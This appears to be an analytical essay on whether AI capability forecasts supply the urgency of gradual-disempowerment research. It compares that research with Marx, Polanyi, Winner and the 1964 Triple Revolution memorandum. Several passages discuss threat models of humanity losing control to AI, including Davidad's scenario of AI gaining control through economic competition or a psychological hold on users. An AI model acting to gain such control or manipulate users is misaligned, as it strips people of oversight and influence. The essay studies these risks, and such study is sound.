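# Do capability forecasts explain the urgency of gradual-disempowerment research?

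## What does it mean to say that forecasts supply the urgency?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025. That July, the same six authors published the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

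Better-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe a faster process, in which a system becomes capable enough to overpower its makers and does so. In the gradual account, no machine has to rebel or even malfunction. A financial firm might replace its traders with software and do well, leading its rivals to do the same. Some years later, a company's board might try to overrule its AI's advice and see the share price fall. Researchers call this kind of danger structural risk because it arises from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one faulty system or malicious user.

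Critics have replied that social theorists made much the same diagnosis long before AI was a concern. If so, the new work may differ in practice mainly in its urgency, and that urgency may come from forecasts that AI will replace human labour early and completely. Testing this idea requires first stating the argument, then defining "urgency" and "forecast".

### The argument, step by step

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from an organisation that advises people on careers, breaks the argument into six claims:

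1. Large social systems such as economies and governments are roughly aligned with human interests. They produce wars and pollution too, but under them humanity has grown in number, become richer and lived longer.
2. Several things maintain that rough fit: voting, consumer demand, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will fit human interests less well.
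4. AI may outcompete people for key roles, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and that can worsen the fit further.
5. Misalignment in one system makes misalignment in others more likely. Powerful economic actors have a long record of influencing governments, for example.
6. People could therefore lose control by degrees, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could go extinct.

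This list includes two kinds of alignment. Explicit alignment is deliberate human steering of institutions, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes, service and attention. Nobody has to intend implicit alignment, so it can operate even under rulers who care nothing for their subjects. Explicit alignment partly depends on implicit alignment, since a strike only works if the employer needs the strikers.

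A state that lives on taxes from wages collects more when its people are healthy, schooled and free to start businesses, so even a government that cares only about revenue has reasons to provide schools and courts. If companies run by AI came to produce most of the output and pay most of the tax, teaching a child would cost the state money and bring little back, and a general strike would barely reduce its revenue. Even with the constitution unchanged and elections held on schedule, the government would have lost one motive for listening to its citizens, which was its dependence on their taxes.

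Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. The governments of these countries live largely on income from oil or other resources, so they depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison is too mild to settle the matter, because these governments still need soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse an order. David Duvenaud, a co-author and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summarizes the mechanism as "life can only get so bad when you're needed." On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described what would change if soldiers were no longer needed either. Anyone who attempts a coup today has to win over commanders and troops, but with a robot army, the plotter would need only the administrator's access.

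One objection is that people would own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud considers that protection worth building but fragile, and compares the owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The analogy is suggestive at best, and Duvenaud concedes having no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep at least a small rent forever. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, several commenters expected some owners to stay in charge. That outcome is power concentration, in which a few people keep control, rather than all people losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, also finds the story most convincing when it involves either misaligned AI or power concentration. This dispute over who ends up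 with power does not affect the third claim, because most people lose their bargaining power either way.

### The claim under test

Much of this is familiar from social theory. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) recounts Harry Braverman's description of how managers split skilled work into narrow steps until workers lost control of production. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) interprets Jacques Ellul as seeing technology as a self-perpetuating system of means detached from ends. The critics of bureaucracy belong to the same tradition.

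Some present-day writers have drawn the connection to AI themselves. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), an essay on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, argued that fears of an AI "Singularity", a sudden break in history caused by superhuman machines, "repackage old worries" about the large systems of modern life. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, and that markets and bureaucracies already look monstrous to the people they harm. Both pieces criticize Singularity thinking in general, so they apply to gradual disempowerment only by extension. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* comes closer to the mechanism of gradual disempowerment. It argues from political economy that AI working exactly as intended could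 corrode liberal democracy merely by amplifying existing trends, above all the concentration of capital.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion made the complaint most directly. The reader agreed with the paper but thought it overlooked a broader trend, already under way, towards disempowerment by bureaucracies and corporations. The reply was that, with AI, those organisations no longer need to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run them. The reader objected that everything before that last step looks the same as the old process. Duvenaud also told 80,000 Hours that "in a sense, this is business as usual", with AI strengthening forces that already push societies towards outcomes nobody would endorse.

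Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, arguing that the gradual scenarios use social science superficially and remain technologically determinist, treating technology as the cause of social change. Jedlička also argues that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. If this description is fair, forecasts matter a great deal to the argument, because a theory in which technology drives society turns any forecast about the technology into a forecast about society.

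The claim being tested is that research on gradual disempowerment differs in practice from older social theory in its urgency, and that this urgency comes from forecasts of AI capability. Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025) is one clear example of this reasoning. It names *Gradual Disempowerment* among the influential predictions of the previous year and cites estimates of coming job losses as the reason to start devising egalitarian policies "right now". Jacobin is a socialist magazine that was already concerned with capital and labour, so the estimates explain the article's urgency but not its politics. One magazine article cannot show that the researchers themselves reason this way.

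### Four parts of urgency

Urgency differs from importance, since a disaster three centuries away may matter enormously and still leave this decade's legislators with nothing pressing to do. A problem is urgent when waiting makes things worse. For gradual disempowerment, how much worse depends on how soon the harm comes, how completely AI replaces people, how reversible the loss is and how long the remedies take. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

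The harm is hard to date because people may lose their leverage well before they suffer for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud imagines a long, comfortable period in which goods and services become very cheap and nobody has much reason to push people further aside. In his scenario, the frightening phase begins later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land, energy or some other basic resource runs short. By then, people without economic or political power are poorly placed to object. A deadline for action would have to fall before they lost their influence, even if life was still pleasant.

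Completeness concerns how much institutions still need people. Full replacement means AI and robots can do essentially every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Partial replacement means AI does many tasks, but some that matter to output or power still require people. Completeness affects whether people keep any bargaining power, as well as the size of the loss. A government that can do without nine-tenths of its workforce may still have to bargain with the remaining tenth, though that tenth might not bargain on behalf of everyone else.

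A missed deadline means permanent defeat, rather than delay, only if the loss of influence cannot be reversed. If a country could restore its citizens' influence as easily in 2070 as in 2030, waiting until 2070 would mean forty bad years but no permanent loss. There are two reasons to doubt that it could. The first is technical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "irreversible entanglement", in which nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. This does not require AI to replace people fully. If a power grid fails without its AI controller, the AI is hard to remove even if millions of people still have jobs elsewhere. The second reason is political. The people with the most reason to reverse course would have lost the means to insist on it.

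That leaves lead time, the years between starting a reform and its being in force and effective. Research comes before the reform and adds to the wait. Let *T* be the year after which people can no longer force a change of course, *L* the lead time of the reform and *R* the years of research that it needs first. The latest safe starting date is then

*T* − *L* − *R*.

In a hypothetical case where *T* is 2060, the reform takes fifteen years and the research takes five, work can safely wait until 2040. If *T* moves forward to 2040, the last safe date is 2020, which has already passed. The last safe date is also 2020 if *T* stays at 2060 but the reform takes thirty-five years, as a change to international institutions might. A slow reform can therefore create as much urgency as an early forecast, and it may be slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

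The formula treats *T* and *L* as separate, but AI may affect both. Duvenaud describes a window in which people still have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. Later, as AI improves, their influence shrinks and the ability to coordinate grows. The key question is then which change comes first. A forecast that put both changes ten years earlier would not alter their order, but everyone would have less time to prepare.

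### Forecasts of when and forecasts of how much

A timing forecast is a claim about when AI will reach a given level of capability or replace a given amount of human work. An extent forecast is a claim about how much human work AI will eventually replace, whatever the date. "AI will do every job by 2040" combines the two, but someone can believe either one without the other. One person might expect AI to do most office work within five years but think people will always be indispensable in some roles, while another might be certain of full replacement but expect it to take a century.

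Claims about how much human work AI will replace are easily confused with claims about when it will do so. Economists often argue that comparative advantage will keep people employable at some wage, because even a worker who is worse at everything can profitably specialise in what they are least bad at. Duvenaud accepts the principle but answers that hiring people may be more trouble than it is worth, much as no firm wants to employ twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. His reply is about how much work people will keep, and it gives no date. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, instead treats the economists' objection as one about timing. He grants that mass unemployment may take quite a while, but says that at some point machines will do everything for less than it costs to feed a person.

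A timing forecast supplies the urgency only if the date it predicts is soon compared with the time needed to carry out the remedies. An early date adds little if the reform takes six months or was already overdue on any plausible date. The forecast must also change what the older theory recommended. If Braverman's readers already had reason to act at once, a prediction about AI cannot have given them that reason.

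An extent forecast must show that AI removes a dependence on people that earlier machines and bureaucracies left in place. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example that cultures have historically had to keep people productive, and so alive, a constraint that lapses once AI makes human labour obsolete. This reasoning does not depend on when that happens. The third of the six claims also contains no date, and concerns what happens if AI labour replaces human labour. An extent forecast may therefore bear on whether the danger exists at all, as well as on how quickly anyone should respond to it.

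Earlier dates do not always strengthen the case. One of the paper's authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that its argument concerns a sustained period of technological unemployment, and that a good objection would be to show that things are likely to move faster. If the transition is quick enough, a coup or an AI takeover might happen before the gradual process can. Past some point, then, a shorter timetable makes gradual disempowerment less urgent, even though it makes AI in general more urgent.

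### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the claim is that, without the forecasts of early dates and full replacement, gradual-disempowerment research only restates older writing on capitalism, bureaucracy and technology. One counterexample would refute this version. It could be a mechanism, a way of measuring influence or a policy, as long as the older theory lacks it and someone who rejects both forecasts would still have reason to adopt it.

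On the weak version, the forecasts affect only how much priority governments and funders should give the problem and how quickly they should act. The diagnosis and the remedies don't depend on them. This version would also be wrong if the forecasts changed what people ought to do. For example, a trade union that expects partial replacement can organise the workers whom employers will still need. If it expects full replacement, it needs a protection that will last after strikes have stopped giving its members leverage, and organising the last indispensable workers more quickly would not provide one.

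## Was earlier social theory less urgent?

If urgency separates gradual-disempowerment research from older social theory, the older work should be less urgent. Some of it is. Karl Marx once described capitalism as undoing itself, which leaves readers with little to do but wait. But Marx also wrote about weavers who had starved, and the political theorist Langdon Winner thought that a society could lose its choice over a technology soon after adopting it. Neither relied on a forecast of what machines would be able to do. A group of American critics did rely on such a forecast in 1964, and a government commission rejected it within two years.

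### Marx on machinery

In *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his private notebooks of 1858, Marx described a factory in which an automatic system of machinery has absorbed the workers' skill. The worker stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator" instead of making the product. Owners keep cutting the labour each product needs, yet under capitalism a product's value is still measured by labour time. Marx thought that as output came to depend more on science than on hours worked, production for exchange would break down, and the workers would take back the surplus labour that owners had been appropriating. Everyone would then have free time to develop their abilities.

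Marx gave no date for any of this, and he expected direct labour to shrink to a subordinate part of production but remain indispensable. He wrote that capital "works towards its own dissolution", and as the independent scholar Martin Spence notes in *Marx against Marx*, nothing in the passage suggests that workers bring about the change by organising. The change follows from the logic of the system. Someone who believed this would have no particular reason to act this year rather than next.

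Marx was nevertheless impatient that winter, because of the international economic crisis that had broken out in 1857 and not because of the theory of machines in the notebooks. Spence describes Marx reporting on the crisis for the *New York Daily Tribune* and hoping that it would set off a revolution, above all in France. In those articles, Marx attributed the crisis to trade, money and debt.

In *Capital Volume One*, published nine years later, Marx treated machinery very differently. He argued that owners bring in machines to cheapen goods and to lengthen the part of the day that people work without pay. The harm he described had already happened, to particular people. By his count, the power loom threw 800,000 English weavers out of work. The hand-loom trade died out over several decades, ending in 1838, and many of the weavers starved. Those who kept jobs in the cotton mills had little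 security. Between 1815 and 1863, Marx counted 20 years of revival and prosperity and 28 of depression and stagnation.

Defenders of the factories consoled workers by saying that their suffering was temporary and that machines took over a trade only gradually, which reduced the harm. Marx replied that the first consolation cancels the second. If machines spread slowly, the people competing with them are miserable for a long time, whereas a quick change causes acute suffering for many people at once. His reply is an early argument against finding gradual change reassuring.

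The remedy in *Capital* is political. Britain's Factory Acts had begun to limit working hours and child labour, and Spence reads Marx as wanting the working class to build on those laws and go well beyond them. That programme was meant to start immediately, though it had no final date.

Later, in *Capital*, Marx described the unemployed as an industrial reserve army. Employers hire them when trade picks up, and in the meantime their presence holds down the wages of those in work. The *Fragment* already contains part of this idea, since Marx says there that owners introduce machines where workers are plentiful rather than scarce. The theory explains how people lose bargaining power long before machines can do all their work. Full replacement would depart from Marx's account, because employers would no longer need the unemployed when trade picked up.

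### Resistance and lock-in

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the best-known account of society correcting itself. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that nineteenth-century governments had tried to treat labour and land as ordinary goods for sale, and that the people this hurt pushed back with factory laws, trade unions and tariffs. He called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement". The correction was neither automatic nor safe, and Polanyi thought the conflict between the two movements had helped bring fascism to power. His remedy was to put markets under democratic control.

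Polanyi set no deadline for action. Writing about the enclosure of English common land, Polanyi argued that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction, because people who lose one living need time to find another. A government that cannot stop a change may still be able to slow it, which is a reason to act promptly whenever the change happens.

Jedlička finds this kind of resistance missing from the gradual-disempowerment scenarios, in which the feedback between systems always makes the danger worse. One reply is that factory workers could push back because their employers needed them, so a future countermovement might lack the means. But landowners and religious reformers, who did not live on factory wages, also campaigned for the factory laws. Still, people replaced by machines would not have the workers' power to stop production.

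In *The Technological Society* (1954), Jacques Ellul, the French critic of technology, described the search for the most efficient method spreading into every part of life until it crowded out other aims. He offered neither the resistance found in Polanyi nor the good outcome Marx expected. The process was well advanced when he wrote, so there was no future deadline for stopping it, and he proposed little that a legislature could pass. Readers could take this as a call to resist at once or as grounds for giving up.

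Among earlier social theorists, Winner came closest to setting a deadline for action. Butterick, who applies Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" to AI, highlights two decisions that determine a technology's political effects: whether to develop it at all, and how to design and arrange it. Both are easiest to make early because, Winner wrote, the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes" once people have bought the equipment, invested their money and formed habits around the technology.

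Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. It worked very well, but only growers with plenty of capital could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Nobody had to intend this result for it to happen.

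In the formula *T* − *L* − *R*, Winner sets *T*, the last moment at which people can still force a change of course, at the point where commitments become hard to reverse. That point depends on how fast people adopt the technology, which an observer can track through purchases, contracts and closures. It has no calendar date and does not depend on how capable the technology eventually becomes, since the harvester only ever picked tomatoes. Butterick makes the corresponding point about AI: the companies are concentrating capital as if mass replacement of labour were coming, whether or not they ever deliver it. Investors do have forecasts, but the lock-in would follow from what they spent, even if those forecasts turned out to be wrong.

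### Present harm as a reason for haste

Most of these writers, if accused of lacking urgency, could rightly point to people who were already suffering. Suppose a practice does an amount of harm *h* each year and a reform would end it. Waiting *d* years allows *h* × *d* of harm, which starts immediately. If the danger is instead a future threshold, waiting may do no harm until the latest safe starting date has passed, and a great deal afterwards. Each English weaver's family even had a deadline of sorts, because no law that Parliament passed in 1850 could help someone who had starved in 1835.

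However, a harm that continues at the same rate gives people as much reason to hurry in 1967 as in 1867, so it is not evidence that the present decade is special, which is what AI forecasters usually want to show. People losing their livelihoods today need unemployment pay, retraining or shorter hours, and their case does not by itself justify years of research into what will protect citizens once a government can do without them. A legislature with time for only one bill might reasonably choose unemployment pay. To change its mind, someone would have to argue that the later loss was close, or that it was irreversible and slow to prevent.

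So the older theory was urgent but, with the partial exception of Winner's, it lacked the kind of future deadline that a forecast can supply.

### The Triple Revolution

On 22 March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum predicting that machines would soon make the existing economic system unworkable. The committee included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. Other members were Michael Harrington, who had written *The Other America*, a book about poverty; Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of Students for a Democratic Society; Bayard Rustin, who had organised the March on Washington; and James Boggs, a car worker in Detroit. The pamphlet edition had 35 co-authors. Myrdal signed with the reservation that he agreed broadly but not entirely.

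The three revolutions were in weaponry, in human rights and in what the authors called "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Cybernation took up most of the memorandum. The committee's argument ran as follows:

1. Cybernated systems can produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labour.
2. Most people can buy goods only because they have a job.
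3. As machines replace them, they fall back on unemployment insurance and welfare, which pay very little.
4. They then buy less, so other workers lose their jobs too, even though the economy could produce enough for everyone.

The conclusion was that government should guarantee every person and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

The committee cited statistics to show that the change had begun. Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the decade, and stood at about 15 per cent for teenagers and 30 per cent for Black teenagers. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work but had none, double the official count. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It also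 reported that a durable machine might now cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.

*The Triple Revolution* declined to give an exact pace, saying that no responsible observer would try. But it told Johnson that the changes would compel radical public measures "in the very near future", and it denied that it was describing a society three or four generations away. It also called the industrial system "no longer viable" and expected no significant creation of private jobs in the coming years. It described promising jobs to Black Americans and other vulnerable workers as a cruel hoax.

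They proposed a long list of more ordinary measures for the transition, including training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, building up to a million low-cost homes a year, and redistributing income through taxes. They also wanted the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. Two committee members, Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, added a note objecting that machines would take the new conventional jobs too, so public works suited the old economy of scarcity better than the coming one of abundance.

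Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, the memorandum starts from the premise that producers will come to need very few people, but its conclusion is hopeful. The committee thought that freedom from dull work would let people become full citizens and that planning bodies under democratic control would direct the economy. It recognised that people without jobs lose their voice, and it wanted trade unions to organise them. But a guaranteed income replaces wages without replacing the power to strike, and the committee did not explain what the unemployed could withhold if the government stopped paying. Kulveit and colleagues start from this gap, which is also why they worry about states that live on oil.

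Lee White, a White House lawyer, answered on 6 April with a polite letter listing what Johnson was already doing, including asking Congress for a commission on technological change. A magazine article from that year, which CESJ (2012) has republished, was less respectful and called the signatories "far-out thinkers". On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the committee's analysis but denied that capitalism could resolve the conflict between jobs and automation. The committee and Monthly Review held nearly the same forecast but disagreed about whether the answer was a guaranteed income or a different economic system.

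### The commission's answer

The worry extended well beyond the signatories. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public in the mid-1960s. That August, Congress passed the law creating the commission. According to The New York Review of Books, the commission's purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", although only two of its fourteen members were economists.

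The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. Its opening chapter rejected the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete. The commissioners agreed that technical change had sped up. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947. But they saw no sharp break and expected none within ten years.

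Their explanation of unemployment rests on simple arithmetic. Let *g* be the growth rate of total output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the rate at which average working hours are falling. Unemployment falls only if

*g* > *p* + *n* − *h*.

For the years ahead, the Commission expected *p* to be about 2.8 per cent for the whole economy and *n* about 1.9 per cent, with hours falling by perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. In the late 1950s it had grown by only 2.4 per cent. The commissioners blamed unemployment on slow growth in demand, which the government had allowed, rather than on machines.

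The Ad Hoc Committee had used similar arithmetic, calculating that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from growing. But the committee and the Commission disagreed about whether more spending would lead employers to hire people. The committee thought that machines were advancing beyond the abilities of many workers, who would stay unemployed whatever the government spent. The Commission pictured applicants in a queue, with those employers liked best at the front, and employers hiring from further back as demand rose. It thought poorly educated workers were unemployed because they were at the back, and that employers would hire them in a boom.

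Events soon provided a test. Unemployment fell from about 5.0 per cent in August 1964 to 3.8 per cent in February 1966, when the Commission's report came out, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). Employment grew by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965. The workers whom the committee had considered least employable gained the most. The Commission found that in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less and from 4.8 to 4.1 per cent among those who had stopped at a high-school diploma, while it barely moved among college graduates. If machines had already been able to meet the extra demand with little human help, firms would have bought machines and hired few of these people.

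The fall in unemployment was not a perfectly clean test. The Commission credited it mainly to tax cuts and other fiscal policy from early 1964, but the war in Vietnam was also growing. The memorandum had already argued that military and space spending was hiding the true scale of unemployment, so its defenders could say that Washington was merely buying more jobs. But that defence concedes the main point, that spending could still create work for people. Two good years could not refute a prediction without a date, but they did count heavily against the claim that the break had already happened.

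The Commission itself forecast that 88.7 million people would be in work by 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964. It assumed that the government would keep demand high and unemployment at 3 per cent. The forecast was too hopeful because 1975 was a recession year with far higher unemployment, but employment had still grown by many millions since 1964.

Five commissioners endorsed the report, which rejected the idea that paid work would end, but regretted that it "lacks the tone of urgency" its subject required. The five were the union leaders Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, along with Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and Whitney Young, director of the National Urban League. They cited a modest forecast of faster growth in productivity and the labour force, but their main reasons concerned the present. They wrote that the obstacles were political and that Black Americans had already waited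 300 years for equality.

### Which proposals outlived the forecast

The Commission kept the guaranteed income in a changed form. It recommended a floor under family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which people earning less than a set amount would receive money from the Treasury instead of paying tax. It cited schemes by the economists Milton Friedman, Robert Lampman and James Tobin, with costs from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year. The commissioners wrote that their concern was economic progress, "not fear of technological change". The memorandum had proposed giving everyone the right to live without a job, but the commissioners thought nearly everyone should earn a living and wanted the floor for those who could not, such as people too old or ill to work.

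The Ad Hoc Committee had also asked for at least $2 billion a year for public works, and the Commission proposed an initial $2 billion for about 500,000 public-service jobs, again for different reasons. Most of the committee saw these jobs as a temporary measure during the transition to an economy that needed few workers, while the Commission wanted a permanent programme for the people employers hired last, in an economy that still needed their work. Both bodies also asked for much more education.

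The advice to give up on full employment depended on the forecast and did not hold up. A president who believed in 1964 that jobs were a false promise would have had less reason to expand demand, and the least educated workers would have missed the improvement that followed. The proposal to regulate the pace of automation did not hold up either, because the Commission considered any deliberate slowing of productivity growth self-defeating.

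The case for an income floor and public jobs did not depend on the forecast, which mainly made those policies more urgent. But the forecast changed the recommendation on full employment. So the weak version of the claim about forecasts, that they affect only priority and speed, is wrong for at least one important policy in 1964.

The episode is much less informative about whether forecasts of AI are right. The Ad Hoc Committee inferred what machines could do from unemployment and productivity figures that weak demand explained better, whereas forecasters today can also test AI systems directly on the tasks in question. The Commission was answering a question about the following ten years. It was calm partly because of a study of 20 major innovations, in which the average time from discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years before 1920 to 14 years after the Second World War. The commissioners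 reasoned that, with a lag that long, most major discoveries that would affect the economy by 1975 must already have reached at least a recognisable stage of commercial development. The same reasoning would be falsely reassuring about a technology that spread within months of its invention.

Their hiring queue is still useful because it distinguishes a shortage of demand from a shortage of work that people can do. If employers hire even the applicants at the back of the queue during a boom, they still need people. If output rises and those applicants stay unemployed, even after training and when they would accept low wages, then a shortage of work that people can do, the explanation that failed in 1964, becomes much more plausible.

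## What timetable and degree of automation do the authors assume?

The Ad Hoc Committee told President Johnson to expect radical change "in the very near future", so two years of falling unemployment could seriously weaken its case. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives no date, so its argument is harder to challenge this way. Some readers have supplied dates, though, and one co-author has since described a version of the problem that hardly depends on modern AI.

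### What Kulveit and colleagues assume

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose power without any single transformative advance, as AI improves in small steps and spreads from one use to the next. Their economic argument is that if AI labour replaces human labour, people lose their wages and the influence that comes with earning them. Someone can accept this and still doubt that the replacement will ever happen.

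The chance of losing influence by this route is the product of two others:

P(loss) = P(replacement) × P(loss | replacement).

Most of the paper's argument is about the last term, the chance that people lose their influence given that AI has replaced them. Suppose a reader thinks replacement has a 20 per cent chance of happening this century and, if it happens, a 50 per cent chance of leading to a loss of influence. The reader's estimate of the overall risk is then 10 per cent. If the paper persuades the reader to raise the second figure to 90 per cent, the estimate rises to 18 per cent, although the reader has learned nothing about the pace of AI.

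But the authors do expect replacement to happen. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) quotes their summary, which says the loss "will be centrally driven by" machines that compete better than people in almost all societal functions, including economic labour, decision making, art and companionship. This is a forecast of extent, and it covers more of life than full replacement of paid work would, since most companionship is unpaid. However, "almost all" implies that people would keep some functions, and the summary does not identify them or consider whether they would give people bargaining power.

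The paper's abstract makes a more cautious claim, that even incremental improvements in AI "can undermine" human influence. This suggests that the harm starts under partial replacement and grows from there. The two wordings are compatible if they describe different amounts of harm. People might lose some say over a company when software takes over a few of its departments, but the sixth claim, that people may become unable even to keep themselves alive, requires far more replacement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sets a high threshold for governments. It takes the paper to mean that states lose their reason to look after citizens once the citizens' labour has no economic value.

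In their own voice, the authors give no date more specific than "soon". They write in the summary that decision-makers at all levels "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement, but they don't say when people would lose their influence. They also worry that AI will outpace regulators, which is a claim about relative speed. If a regulator needs six years to write a rule and companies replace their systems every year, the rule will always be out of date, whether the first system appears in 2030 or 2080. But the worry depends on AI changing quickly once it starts to matter, so a forecast of slow progress would weaken it.

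The only dated forecast in the paper is one it cites from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024, Critch gave a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, with 80 per cent of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. That implies a 40 per cent chance of extinction by this route in that decade. People would presumably lose the power to change course before they died out, so *T* in the formula *T* − *L* − *R* would be earlier than the date of extinction. A reform that began in 2025 and took fifteen years would come into force in 2040, too late to prevent most of the danger Critch foresaw.

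None of the paper's six claims uses this forecast, and the argument would be the same without it, so the critics seem to be wrong about where its urgency comes from. Still, quoting such an alarming number affects how readers see the problem.

The summary also contains a reason for haste that has little to do with AI's progress. The authors write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. In the formula, this means *R*, the years of research needed before a reform can begin, is unknown and may be large. This reason would be weak if *T* were two centuries away, but it doesn't require *T* to be close.

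### How many years "gradual" means

The word "gradual" describes how long disempowerment takes, not when it starts, but readers may take it to mean there is plenty of time. Mowshowitz warns against this. In his reading, the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover and might still take just a few years. The term is similar to "slow takeoff", which AI researchers use for a relatively smooth rise to superhuman AI that can also be over in a handful of years. Benjamin Todd, whose summary of the paper Mowshowitz discusses, suggested that the disempowerment could happen over perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come faster than that.

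The researcher known as Davidad, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, put human extinction ten to twenty years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away. The dates differ because AI without the robots to do most physical work would have trouble running a world without people, but it might already gain control through economic competition or its psychological hold on its users. The earlier date therefore assumes that AI has replaced only some workers. Millions of builders and nurses could still be working when humans lost control, and they could still strike, so Davidad must think that they would not strike or that striking would not be enough.

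Mowshowitz finds these dates plausible and thinks it possible that the decisive moment has already passed. The example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a capable model once copies are everywhere, and Mowshowitz thought it possible that people were no longer willing to take any of the remaining ways out. If so, *T* is in the past, and hurrying to protect human control would achieve nothing. Mowshowitz presents all these dates as judgements and gives no calculation for them.

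Mowshowitz also assumes more replacement than Davidad's argument requires. The essay divides the future into two phases. In the first, people must make AI do what its users want and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, the second phase begins, in which AI outperforms people by a growing margin in essentially every domain and they must somehow stay in charge. Mowshowitz also states an assumption that the paper leaves implicit: owners will let their AI systems act autonomously because those who insist on supervising them will lose to those who don't. How much work AI can do is a separate question from how much authority people give it. A bank could let software make all its lending decisions while still employing thousands of people, and a law could require human approval of decisions that software would make better.

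Mowshowitz's case for acting early depends only partly on dates. He argues that limiting the use of AI is much harder than pausing its development, because every firm or country that hands over more decisions gains an advantage over those that hold back. Preventing this process would take unprecedented coordination, even if people started in advance. The lead time, *L*, is therefore very long, which is a reason to start early even if full replacement is decades away.

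### A break, or more of the same

Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, most emphasizes the moment when people stop being needed. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud complained that most economists refuse to consider machines that can compete with people in every domain, and that their models go no further than machines that complement human workers very well. Both this complaint and the title of Duvenaud's article for *The Guardian*, "Better at everything", concern how far replacement will go.

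One of Duvenaud's political examples requires much less automation. Duvenaud told Wiblin that governments can tolerate strikes and blocked roads today because most people have jobs and can't spend all day protesting. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing but free time, the disruption could become too much for the state to survive, and the state would restrict their freedom. People living on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, would have a strong motive to protest, because their only way to get richer would be to persuade the government to pay their own group more, possibly at the expense of others. In this example, people lose liberties even though only some workers have been replaced. But the other 60 or 70 per cent of the population would still be occupied, and some of them would presumably have jobs that the government depended on.

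Duvenaud is much less specific about dates. The year 2028, mentioned early in the interview that 80,000 Hours published, is Wiblin's hypothetical date for a breakthrough in making AI follow instructions. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning that almost everything Duvenaud values has been destroyed. That figure covers sudden AI takeovers as well as gradual disempowerment, so it isn't a forecast of the gradual process alone. Duvenaud told Wiblin that it would drop to 5 or 10 per cent if a future full of competing, intelligent beings counted as a good one. The expected technology is the same in both answers, so most of the 70 to 80 per cent comes from a judgement about which futures are worth having.

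Duvenaud sets an event as the deadline, telling Wiblin that institutions must improve before it becomes too obvious that there is "no alpha in humans" ("alpha" is investors' slang for returns above the market's). At that point, spending on people's education would return less than spending on machines, and the people asking for better institutions would no longer have the power to get them. Winner's deadline was also an event, but it depended on how many people had bought and built around a technology, whereas Duvenaud's depends on how capable the technology has become.

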